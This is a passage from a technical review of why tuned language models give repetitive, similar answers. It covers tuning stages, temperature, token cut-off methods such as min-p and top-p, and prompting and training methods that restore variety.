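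Fortier and colleagues also tested an Instruct model, OLMo 3 7B, but it lost much less variety in preference tuning than Karouzos and colleagues reported for the Instruct line. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Fortier and colleagues used Jiang and colleagues' 100 open-ended requests, while Karouzos and colleagues averaged over very different tasks. The next table shows the Instruct line's losses on five of these tasks, again as percentages of the base model's variety.

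| Task | Lost in instruction tuning | Lost in preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Varied user requests (WildBench) | 61% | 2% |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 65% | 11% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 49% | 9% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 37% | 44% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 9% | 63% |

On the open-ended tasks, instruction tuning caused most of the loss of variety. The large average loss during preference tuning came mainly from tasks such as summarizing a given article, where users need less variety.

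The sampling settings differed too. Fortier and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, which generally allow more variety than the 0.6 and 0.95 in the OLMo study. Karouzos and colleagues found that their settings reduced the base model's variety by 11% compared with its recommended ones. That is small compared with a loss of 62%, but they checked only the base model, so the settings could still affect the comparison between later stages.

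Qiu and colleagues measured similarity between models, which is harder to trace to a stage. The distance between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 fell by about a third in preference tuning, as if the two models had moved towards each other. But two models can score as more alike simply because each has become more repetitive. If every embedding has length one, the average distance between answers from models A and B is:

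D_AB = (D_A + D_B)/2 + g²/2

Here D_A and D_B are the average distances within each model, and g is the distance between the two models' average embeddings. Suppose D_A and D_B are both 0.22 and g²/2 is 0.03, so D_AB is 0.25. If preference tuning reduces D_A and D_B to 0.14 but leaves the average embeddings as far apart as before, D_AB falls by about a third, to 0.17.

Fortier and colleagues found that both model families became more repetitive during preference tuning, so this effect probably explains some of the drop in differences between them. Both recipes also come from the Allen Institute for AI, so the pair is a poor stand-in for two competing companies. However, by the end of tuning, the models differed more in their use of headings, stock openings and stock closings than they had after instruction tuning.

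The evidence suggests that these models lost most of their variety on open-ended requests during instruction tuning. Preference tuning is therefore less likely to be the main cause, although raters' tastes can also influence which example answers developers choose. The evidence doesn't show whether the models were imitating other models' writing or showing tendencies learned in pretraining, because both explanations predict a loss of variety at this stage.

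### An experiment that could decide

To separate the effects of copying and pretraining, researchers would need to vary the pretraining text and the tuning examples independently. They could start by tuning base models with different pretraining text on the same examples. The talkie project's two base models, one trained on pre-1931 text and the other on web pages, would suit this test. After tuning, the two models should still have different favourite ideas if those ideas come from pretraining, but both should adopt the teacher model's favourites if they come from copying.

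The reverse test would tune several copies of one base model, each on a different set of examples. One set would contain answers by people, another answers by a single model, and a third a mix of answers by models from several companies. All the sets should answer the same requests at similar lengths. If pretraining determines the favourites, every copy should have the same ones. If they come from other models' writing, each copy should resemble the sources of its examples, and the copy tuned on people's answers should be the most varied.

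Researchers could then give all the models the same preference tuning and measure their similarity again to find out how much raters' tastes add to it. They would need to label the ideas in the answers as well as compute embedding similarity.

Sun and colleagues' two tuning experiments followed the same plan on a small scale, but they tested whether a classifier could tell the models apart, not how varied the answers were. They also used no examples written by people, and their Llama and Gemma base models had probably learned from much of the same web text. A fuller experiment could still start small, since each of Fortier and colleagues' main tuning runs took only about three hours on one graphics processor.

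## What temperature does to variety and coherence

Many users can change a chatbot's temperature, though few can retrain it. Raising the temperature should make the text more varied, but the same calculation also makes the text more likely to stop making sense.

### Why variety costs coherence

Temperature acts only on the scores that a model gives to tokens. If "candle" and a fragment of computer code have the same score after "Time is a", a higher temperature raises their probabilities equally, though only "candle" makes a metaphor. Unsuitable tokens also far outnumber suitable ones at most points in a text.

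Suppose that at a temperature of 1, ten suitable tokens share 99.99% of the probability equally, and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.01%. The chance that a 500-token text contains only suitable tokens is 0.9999^500, or about 95%. In this example, raising the temperature to about 1.35 increases the chance of choosing an unsuitable token to 1% for each token generated, and fewer than 1% of texts would then avoid one.

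| Temperature | Chance of an unsuitable token, per draw | 500-token texts without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 95% |
| 1.2 | 0.19% | 38% |
| 1.3 | 0.59% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3.6% | almost none |

Real text is less regular than text generated at low temperature, and one odd word needn't ruin a passage. But later tokens build on earlier mistakes, which is how GPT-2 came to describe the unicorns in one passage as cattle.

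*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives a model's probabilities for the next token in a sentence about rainbows, at the point where the sentence names what is refracted, reflected and dispersed. At a temperature of 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3%, and the six most likely tokens together have almost 100%. At a temperature of 3, "light" has only 34.4% and the six together have about 54%, so nearly half of all draws would produce some other token.

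### What experiments have found

*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tests the popular idea that temperature controls creativity. The researchers gave Llama 2-Chat 70B, an old tuned model, the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. Thirty-six people rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales. To rate novelty, they compared each story with the one the model writes when it always picks the most likely token.

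Each one-unit increase in temperature raised the stories' novelty rating by about 0.31 points and their incoherence rating, or how hard they were to follow, by about 0.24 points. Temperature had no detectable effect on how typical the stories were or how well their sentences fitted together. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the link with novelty weak and the link with incoherence moderate. Those labels depend on how much of the variation in ratings their whole statistical model explains, including differences between raters, so the two effects may be closer in strength than the labels suggest.

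Even so, the stories were mostly easy to follow. One likely reason is that the researchers sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, a method called top-k sampling, because quality would otherwise have dropped quickly. The experiment therefore probably understates how much temperature alone reduces coherence.

The researchers also generated 100 stories at each temperature and used a computer to compare them with the same baseline story. Raising the temperature above 1 moved the wording little further from the baseline, and the ranges of meaning at different temperatures overlapped heavily. They conclude that a higher temperature makes it easier to find variety in a small sample but doesn't produce new kinds of story.

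Vocabulary responds more reliably to temperature. Milička and colleagues published a collection of generated texts in 2025 and calculated the share of distinct words in a moving 100-word window for texts generated at temperatures of 0 and 1. Vocabulary was at least as varied at 1 as at 0 in every comparison except DeepSeek V3's Czech texts. Several Anthropic models came close to human variety at both settings. Some of the increase may only reflect fewer repetitive loops, which were a problem at 0. The measure also covers only variety within each text, so a hundred stories with the same plot could all score well.

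Temperatures up to 1 may do little harm to a tuned model's output. Grover tested three models on 240 short arithmetic problems, both always taking the most likely token and sampling at a temperature of 1. Accuracy hardly changed for the two tuned models (11.7% to 12.1% for one, 30.4% to 30.3% for the other), but fell from 5.8% to 3.8% for the base model. This is weak evidence that tuning made the difference, because the models also differed in size and design, and the base model almost never followed the instruction to give only a number.

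Extra variety is useful only if it adds more acceptable answers. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures precision and recall separately. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible, judged against a reference such as human writing. Recall is the share of the reference that the model's output covers. In the paper's experiments, lowering the temperature usually improved precision, but raising it often failed to improve recall.

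Their explanation is that few tokens fit any given context. Using a strong model's probabilities, they estimated that 90% of the probability falls on about 0.03% of the vocabulary in programming problems and 3.9% in stories. Most of the tokens that a higher temperature promotes are outside that small set. For texts of L tokens, they prove a limit on recall:

recall ≤ (s/λ) × exp(ZL/T)

Here s is the share of all possible texts that occur in the reference, and Z is the largest gap between any two of the model's token scores. A text counts in full if the model gives it at least λ times its reference probability, so the constant λ sets how strict the measure is. As T rises, the exponential shrinks towards 1 and the limit falls towards s/λ, which is tiny because almost all possible token sequences are nonsense. At ordinary temperatures, the limit is too loose to rule anything out, so evidence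 at those temperatures has to come from experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to write multiplications of two-digit numbers, with some digits rare in the training data. Raising the temperature first improved recall, then reduced it to zero. They also had Llama 3.1 models attempt 165 programming-contest problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Here they measured recall as the increase in the chance of at least one correct program when a model had 100 attempts instead of one. As the temperature increased, recall rose little or not at all before declining.

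Verine and colleagues suggest training models for wide coverage first, then lowering the temperature to recover precision. One of their training methods raised a small OLMo model's recall on stories from 8.9% to 12.6% with almost no loss of precision. With Llama 3.2 3B, recall rose from 8.1% to 19.0%, but precision fell from 77.4% to 59.9%.

### Tokens and whole texts

The usual temperature setting changes the probabilities of one token at a time. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with changing the probabilities of complete texts. The two formulas look alike:

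Token by token: p_T(token | text so far) ∝ p(token | text so far)^(1/T)

Whole text: p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ_y′ p(y′)^(1/T)

The first is the usual temperature formula, written with probabilities instead of scores. In the second, y is a complete text, and the sum is over every text the model could write.

Raising the temperature can make a language model's texts less diverse. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that a higher temperature increases the entropy of a single draw, but they dispute the common claim that it always makes the texts more diverse. For example, suppose a model asked for a joke tells one of 1,000 equally likely jokes 90% of the time and refuses in one fixed sentence 10% of the time. The first token decides between joking and refusing, and the second picks the joke.

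| Temperature | Refusals, token by token | Effective number of answers | Refusals, whole text | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 982 | 92.5% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 10% | 694 | 10% | 694 |
| 2 | 25% | 312 | 1.0% | 986 |

Raising the temperature token by token makes the refusal more common, because the refusal begins with the less likely first token and is the only answer that token leads to. Applying the temperature to whole texts instead makes the refusal rarer, because it is far more likely than any single joke and a higher temperature flattens the distribution.

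According to *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, whole-text temperature also tends to preserve a model's fluency and coherence. It does so because the probability of a complete text depends on what follows each word. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, but the first has one natural ending, while the second has its probability spread evenly over ten, as it might be when a sentence has gone wrong. Token-level temperature leaves the two words equally likely at every setting, whereas a whole-text temperature of 0.5 raises the first word's share to 91%. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) uses a case of this kind to prove that token-level temperature can't always reproduce the whole-text version.

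This protection is clearest at temperatures below 1. At a whole-text temperature of 2, the first word's share falls to 24%, because the ten endings after the second word get more weight. This adds useful variety if those endings are good, but not if they are nonsense.

According to Zhang and colleagues' theory of typicality bias, preference tuning sharpens the probability distribution over whole answers, so raising the temperature, which acts on each token, doesn't simply undo it.

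Exact sampling from the whole-text distribution is impractical because its formula includes a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of only 20 tokens. Building the text one token at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since the correct probability of each token depends on everything that could follow it. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) derives the correct adjustment for diffusion models, which can fill in tokens out of order. It consists of the usual temperature adjustment plus a term that sums over all possible completions.

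Researchers therefore use approximations. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* proposes drawing complete texts from the model and accepting or rejecting each one, which avoids computing the sum but can discard many of them. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* draws a limited pool of texts with ordinary temperature, then weights each one to correct for the difference between the two formulas.

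Whole-text methods don't always produce better writing, however. Top-k and top-p sampling also work token by token, and rescaling the probabilities of the tokens they keep at each step distorts the relative probabilities of complete texts. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) built versions that avoid this distortion and tested them on the Pythia models. In most configurations, these versions did worse than ordinary top-k and top-p sampling.

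### Cutting off unlikely tokens

If unlikely tokens cause most of the damage, removing them before each draw should make higher temperatures safer. Four methods do this in different ways:

- Top-k keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens.
- Top-p keeps just enough of the likeliest tokens to reach a total probability of p.
- Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the likeliest token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and a top token at 60%, the threshold is 6%.
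- Top-H adds tokens in order of probability until the entropy of the kept set would exceed a set fraction of the full distribution's entropy. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, use a fraction of 0.4.

To compare them, we can use the earlier scores for the word after "Time is a" (3 for "river", 2 for "thief", 1 for "teacher" and 0 for "candle") and add 1,000 unsuitable words with a score of −9 each. The unsuitable words have a combined probability of 0.4% at a temperature of 1 and 53% at a temperature of 2. The table shows which words remain when the software applies the temperature first and the cut-off second.

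| Method | Kept at T = 1 | Kept at T = 2 | Chance of an unsuitable word at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | all 1,004 | all 1,004 | 53% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 4 suitable, 46 unsuitable | 4 suitable, 46 unsuitable | 4.9% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | river, thief, teacher | 4 suitable, 812 unsuitable | 48% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | river, thief, teacher | 4 suitable | 0% |
| Top-H, fraction 0.4 | river | 4 suitable, 110 unsuitable | 11% |

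Top-p and min-p keep the same three words at a temperature of 1, but at 2, top-p keeps 816 words and min-p keeps four. The four suitable words then have only 47% of the probability, so top-p adds 812 unsuitable ones to reach 90%. Min-p's threshold is 2.1%, a tenth of the probability of "river" (21.4%). "Candle" passes with 4.8%, but min-p excludes the unsuitable words because each has only 0.05%.

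The order of the two steps matters. If the software made the cut first, at a temperature of 1, top-p would keep only its three words, and changing the temperature afterward could not bring the unsuitable ones back. Even min-p would let in all 1,000 unsuitable words in this example at temperatures above about 5.2.

Min-p works well in the example because a wide gap separates the good words from the bad ones. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues object that min-p bases its threshold only on the most likely token. Two distributions with the same top probability get the same threshold, even if one has several strong alternatives and the other has a long tail of weak ones. Top-H uses the whole distribution, but in the example, at a temperature of 1, it excludes the bad words by allowing only "river".

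In Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' creative-writing test with Llama 3.1 8B, top-p's win rate fell by 34.06% between temperatures of 1 and 2, while top-H's fell by 3.78%. Top-H also beat min-p. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so human readers might not agree with the results.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues say that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of school maths problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. But accuracy still fell as the temperature rose, and the best score in that comparison was 36.1%, with top-p at a temperature of 0.7. On a harder science test, min-p scored 24.6% at a temperature of 3, while top-p scored below 1%. Min-p kept the model producing usable answers, but they were no more accurate than guesses, which would score about 25% because each question has four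 options.

Nguyen and colleagues also had 54 people rate sets of three stories written by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity, on a scale from 1 to 10. They reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and disagreed. The original paper omitted a third of the scores, those for sampling with no cut-off, but Nguyen and colleagues later added them to its table.

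The original analysis also combined all the settings in a single test. One setting used top-p with p at 0.1, which leaves very few tokens and gave top-p diversity scores of about 2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used the settings meant to produce high diversity. They compared min-p with each alternative at three temperatures, testing quality and diversity separately. Min-p was significantly better in five of these 12 tests, but in only one after a standard correction for multiple tests. In their written comments, more raters preferred sampling with no cut-off than preferred min-p.

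The methods may still differ in quality. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and the correction makes small differences hard to detect. A more basic problem is that everyone rated the same three stories for each setting, so even a reliable difference in scores might reflect those stories rather than the sampling method.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study in response, with longer stories and different settings, and say it reinforced their findings. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the new data, min-p beat the alternatives only in conditions where it scored lower than it did in others. For example, in the high-diversity setting, min-p had an advantage at a temperature of 2, but its quality and diversity ratings were lower than at a temperature of 1.

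The two groups are partly answering different questions. Nguyen and colleagues compare methods at the same temperature, since users often choose a temperature and keep it. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the best result each method gives after equal tuning. In a large test on maths problems, with 31 temperatures and several cut-off values, they found almost no advantage for min-p. They accept that the original data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures, where the results are worse overall. Someone committed to a high temperature may therefore gain from min-p, but someone who wants the best stories may do as well with a temperature near 1 and any of the usual methods.

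## Why temperature does little to set tuned models apart, and what does more

A higher temperature makes one model's answers more varied, until they stop making sense. It does much less to make one company's model sound different from another's, because temperature never changes a model's most likely token. If two models share that token, they still share it at a higher temperature. Tuning also leaves few other likely tokens that a higher temperature could make more common.

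### Shared favourites stay favourites

Suppose two models both give "river" the highest score after "Time is a" but rank the other words differently. The first gives "river" 3, "thief" 2, "teacher" 1 and "candle" 0, as in the earlier example. The second swaps the scores for "thief" and "candle". The table shows how often two draws produce the same word.

| Temperature | Both draws from the first model | One draw from each model |
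|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 75% |
| 1 | 48% | 44% |
| 2 | 32% | 29% |
| 5 | 26% | 25% |

Raising the temperature makes matches rarer in both columns. The difference between the columns, which is what a user gains by switching models, is never more than about four percentage points. It shrinks towards zero at high temperatures, where both models choose almost evenly among the four words.

The two models' answers therefore match less often at a high temperature, but only because each model's answers vary more. Their typical answers remain as similar as before. If hundreds of metaphors were collected from each model, the river would still be the most common in both sets.

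### Few alternatives to promote

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much choice a model has as it writes. Their measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of options for each token, calculated from the average entropy per token:

B = exp(H/N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole answer and N is its length in tokens.

The researchers sampled 50 answers per prompt from base and tuned Llama models, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. The tuned models' branching factor was typically two to five times lower than the base models'. At the start of some answers, it was 1.2 instead of 12. A branching factor of 12 is like a choice among 12 equally likely tokens, while 1.2 is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would change that split to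 81/19, but the choice would still be between the same two tokens.

Tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. Reasoning models may have an even lower branching factor than ordinary tuned models. On exam questions, models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a lower one at every length that Yang and colleagues compared.

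These figures may understate the alternatives available at a higher temperature. The researchers used a top-p of 0.9 and calculated entropy after the cut-off, so a step where one token has at least 90% of the probability counts as offering no choice. Averaging over a whole answer can also hide the few steps that matter most, such as choosing the word that names the metaphor.

The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, the researchers replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. A model's earlier words therefore narrow its later choices even without tuning, but a tuned model starts with a lower branching factor.

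If tuned models have few alternatives, sampling settings should affect them less. The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The table compares accuracy at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 with accuracy at a temperature of 1 and no cut-off.

| Model | 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 1.0, no cut-off | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
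| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, tuned | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

Yang and colleagues summarize this as a change of typically less than 10% for tuned models and up to 31% for base models. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B is a clear exception, though it still changed less than its base version. Accuracy also measures variety only indirectly, since a model can give high probability to the right answer to a physics question and still have many ways to begin a story.

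An assistant-style opening can make a base model's output more predictable too. The researchers had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, with the much smaller tuned Llama 3 8B supplying one word whenever the base model's most likely next word had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped. The researchers suggest that tuning mainly steers a model onto predictable paths it had already learned. Fortier and colleagues' experiment with "Sure! Happy to help." is consistent with this. However, the method itself may explain some of the drop, because the tuned model supplied words exactly where the base model's predictions were least certain.

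### When one answer is far ahead

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report a more extreme case in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability. In 200 separate attempts at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it answered B every time.

The model's scores show why. The researchers measured the gap between the two highest-scoring answers in nats. At a temperature of 1, each nat multiplies the odds of the leading answer over the other by about 2.7. Across four tasks of this kind, the gap ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats. For the choice between A and B, it was 6.5 nats without the instruction about percentages and 14.75 with it, so asking for variety made the model favor its leading answer more strongly.

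With only two options and a gap of g nats, the probability of drawing the lower-scoring one is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(g/T))

The table applies this formula to three gaps. The last column gives the temperature at which the lower-scoring option would come up 30% of the time.

| Gap in nats | Draws of the alternative at T = 1 | At T = 2 | Temperature needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 8 | 4.4 |
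| 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10.9 |
| 14 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 1,100 | 16.5 |

OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o accepts temperatures up to 2. Raising the temperature that far makes a real difference when the gap is 3.75 nats, but almost none when it is 14. A temperature near 17 would balance A and B, but it would also fill a longer answer with unsuitable tokens.

A model can give the same answer very often without matching other models. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of attempts, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. Five other tuned models favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. A user could get a different number by switching models, even though it would be hard to move most of these models off their favourites by changing the temperature.

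These tasks ask for a single short answer, and GPT-4o is a model from 2024. A model writing a story has many more points where it could branch, and the gap is probably much smaller at some of them. The 14-nat case therefore shows how little effect temperature can have, but we can't infer its usual effect from it.

### Direct tests

Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 on their 100 everyday requests. To keep the text coherent, they used min-p, which removes tokens much less likely than the top one. The most extreme repetition became less common, but 81% of answer pairs still had an embedding similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

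Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so this run tested repetition within a model, not similarity between models. It also tested temperature and min-p together. If the software applies temperature first, the min-p setting in this run removes every token more than 4.6 nats below the most likely one, so an alternative 14 nats below would never appear. And as the stricter baseline showed, two answers to the same prompt can score above 0.7 even when their ideas are quite different.

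Liwei Jiang, the study's lead author, also raised the temperature in an informal trial, according to KQED's *The AI ‘Hivemind’* (2026). She asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a 50-word story about a colourful toad who goes on an adventure. The model repeatedly named the toad Ziggy or Pip, and a hungry hawk and mushrooms often appeared. The article doesn't give the temperature or the number of stories, so the trial is only an illustration.

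Temperature also has little effect on a model's average style. Milička and colleagues compared texts generated at temperatures 0 and 1 on their dimensions of vocabulary and grammar. They found no systematic effect in English or Czech, and each model's results at the two settings were usually similar. One exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo when it was used to continue text without chat formatting. It imitated the English originals very well at 1 and very badly at 0.

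Instructions had a larger effect than temperature. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a long system prompt taken from ChatGPT, its English style became closer to the style of GPT-4 and its successors than to its own style with a short prompt. But they compared temperatures only up to 1, and an average can stay the same while individual texts become more varied.

Temperature still adds some variety. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, sampled 15 answers per prompt from Qwen3 8B, a tuned reasoning model, at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. The share of distinct answers rose with the temperature. That comparison doesn't show whether the extra answers at the highest settings were good.

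Some current models, such as Claude 5 Sonnet, ignore the temperature setting, so not every user can experiment with it. Earlier Claude models accept it, but Schaeffer and colleagues report that Anthropic advises against setting temperature and top-p together. Anyone can change the prompt, and several studies suggest that this has more effect than changing the temperature.

### Changing the prompt

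Jang and colleagues compared the two approaches. They had GPT-4o answer opinion-survey questions as people with given ages, incomes, political parties and other traits. When they repeated the same question 50 times for the same person, the model gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of 100 cases.

They then varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description. This raised the average entropy of the answers by 0.417 nats, compared with 0.069 for raising the temperature to 1.5 and 0.003 for changing only spaces, punctuation and the words introducing the prompt. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to those in the real survey, so the new answers weren't random noise.

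Rephrasing also helped when there were no options to reorder. On five open-ended survey tasks, varying the wording raised the entropy of four smaller models' answers by an average of 0.98 nats, which corresponds to multiplying the effective number of answers by about 2.7.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested fixed rewordings on creative requests. They asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, using the plain prompt and five alternatives:

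- adding the word "creative"
- asking for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés
- asking for inspiration from an unexpected domain
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- telling the model to consider what most language models would write, then do something else

All five increased the variety of each model's answers, on average across the topics. The poet instruction had the largest effect. The "effective number of directions" measures the number of independent ways in which the answers' embeddings differ. The table's two rows on ideas come from a smaller sample that a language model labelled.

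| Measure | Plain prompt | Poet instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Effective directions within a model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective directions between models' average answers | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Effective directions, all models together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Average embedding distance, all models together | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Most common idea, as a share of classifiable answers | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

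Longer answers can't explain the gain, because the poet instruction produced the shortest ones, about a quarter shorter than with the plain prompt.

The effect on ideas is less clear. The most common idea became less common, but the increase in the effective number of ideas varied too much across topics to distinguish from chance. The method could also have missed new ideas, because it counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 labelled answers expressed it. The share of answers that fitted no counted idea roughly doubled, from 20% to 39–45%. Those answers could contain many rare ideas or just wording that was hard to classify. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

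The rewordings did little to separate the models. The spread of their average answers rose by 4% with the unexpected-domain prompt and fell by 3–12% with the other four, although the answers varied in slightly more directions. Wenger and Kenett's bold-and-original prompt increased the distance between different models' answers, but that can happen simply because each model's own answers become more varied.

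For metaphors, switching models added variety even with the plain prompt. The average distance between two models' answers, calculated from Schaeffer and colleagues' figures, was about 0.35, compared with 0.195 between two answers from the same model. A better prompt makes each model's answers more varied, but it doesn't replace the different favourites that some models already have.

### Asking for several answers at once

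Someone using verbalized sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues proposed, might ask for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The most typical reply is then a set of different jokes rather than a single typical joke. The prompt can also ask only for answers with a probability below a limit such as 10%, and lower limits produced more variety.

In the researchers' tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, measured by embeddings. One prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary request, all three printed examples began with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

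People also noticed the difference. For each type of writing, 30 raters scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Type of writing | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all the gain for jokes came from asking for a list, while most of the gain for poems and stories came from asking for the probabilities.

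Verbalized sampling also balanced quality and variety better than an ordinary request when Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models gained more variety than smaller ones. The basic version of the method somewhat reduced quality, particularly in smaller models, and asking for too many answers at once made the answers worse. A language model judged the quality, so its biases could have affected the quality scores.

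Some of the variety that tuning seems to remove evidently remains in the model. On poems, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 45.4% for variety. After instruction and preference tuning with the Tülu 3 recipe, it scored 10.8% with an ordinary request but about 30% with verbalized sampling.

Jang and colleagues found the same contrast in their simpler tasks. When GPT-4o drew one answer at a time from a stated distribution, about 52% of the probability went to the wrong answers. When it wrote out the probabilities or a list of 20 draws, only about 3% went to the wrong answers. Software can then make the random choice, which avoids the model's poor sampling.

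These studies measured variety within single models, and the effect on similarity between models could be mixed. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states with probabilities, its average probabilities closely matched how often the states' names appear in a public collection of pretraining text. If other models learned similar frequencies, verbalized sampling could move them all towards the same distribution. Answers from two different models would then match less often than when every model answers "California", but the models wouldn't have become more distinctive.

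### Reasoning in several languages

Xu and Zhang changed the language a model reasons in before it answers. They started the reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking", then started the final answer with an instruction to write in English. They compared 15 answers reasoned in one language with 15 that were each reasoned in a different language.

On one set of 100 open-ended prompts, Qwen3 8B gave about 4.3 meaningfully different answers out of 15, as judged by a classifier, when it reasoned in English and 6.2 when it reasoned in Hebrew. Mixing 15 languages raised the count to 6.6. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, mixing languages raised it from 3.1 to 4.2. On the first set, mixing languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at a temperature of 2.

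The reason for the gain isn't settled. Languages whose internal representations were further from English tended to produce more varied answers, which fits the researchers' suggestion that each language leads the model to a different region of what it has learned. The model may also reason less reliably in some languages, so some of the added variety could be errors. Errors are probably not the main explanation, because using a single non-English language lowered the average quality score by only about one to two points out of 100, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

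Asking for novel answers sometimes works better than mixing languages. On questions about cultural values, it increased the variety of Qwen3 32B's answers by 13.3 points, compared with 10.3 for mixing languages. Each test compared answers from a single model, so the results don't show whether different companies' models would become less alike. Mixing languages also requires control over the start of the model's reasoning, which is practical with downloadable models but not in an ordinary chat window.

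### Training that preserves variety

Changes to training could reduce repetition without special prompts from users. Yang and colleagues compared versions of one model tuned in different ways. On a story-writing task, instruction tuning cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Preference tuning with standard DPO, or with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, cut it further to about 2.17. Iterative DPO, which keeps collecting new comparisons of the model's latest answers, avoided part of this further loss.

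The training stage that needs changing may depend on the model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, instruction tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, instruction tuning reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. A developer who changed only one stage could leave much of the narrowing in place.

Jang and colleagues tested whether doing less tuning would help. They calculated the difference between a base model's weights and its tuned version's, then added varying amounts of that difference to the base model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of probability on the wrong answers was 20% with none of the difference added, 29% with half, 46% with all of it and 52% with 125%. Half-strength tuning preserved much of the model's ability to sample, but this test didn't measure its effect on other abilities a useful chatbot needs, such as following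 instructions.

They propose three changes that they have not tried: training models to match a distribution when a user states one, rewarding groups of answers instead of single answers, and evaluating models on repeated answers to the same prompt. They suggest rewarding groups of answers because a model rewarded for each answer separately does best by always giving the highest-scoring one.

Training can also restore variety. Skobelev and colleagues showed this for survey answers, and Verine and colleagues showed it for stories. Neither group measured whether models from different companies became less alike.

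Training can make models differ in style, as Sun and colleagues showed with differently tuned copies of one base model. Whether it makes their ideas differ would depend on what developers train them to do. If two companies both trained their models to match the range of answers people give, an answer from one model would match an answer from the other about as often as two people's answers match. The models would repeat each other much less than today's models do, even though neither had ideas of its own.

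### Whether only retraining can help

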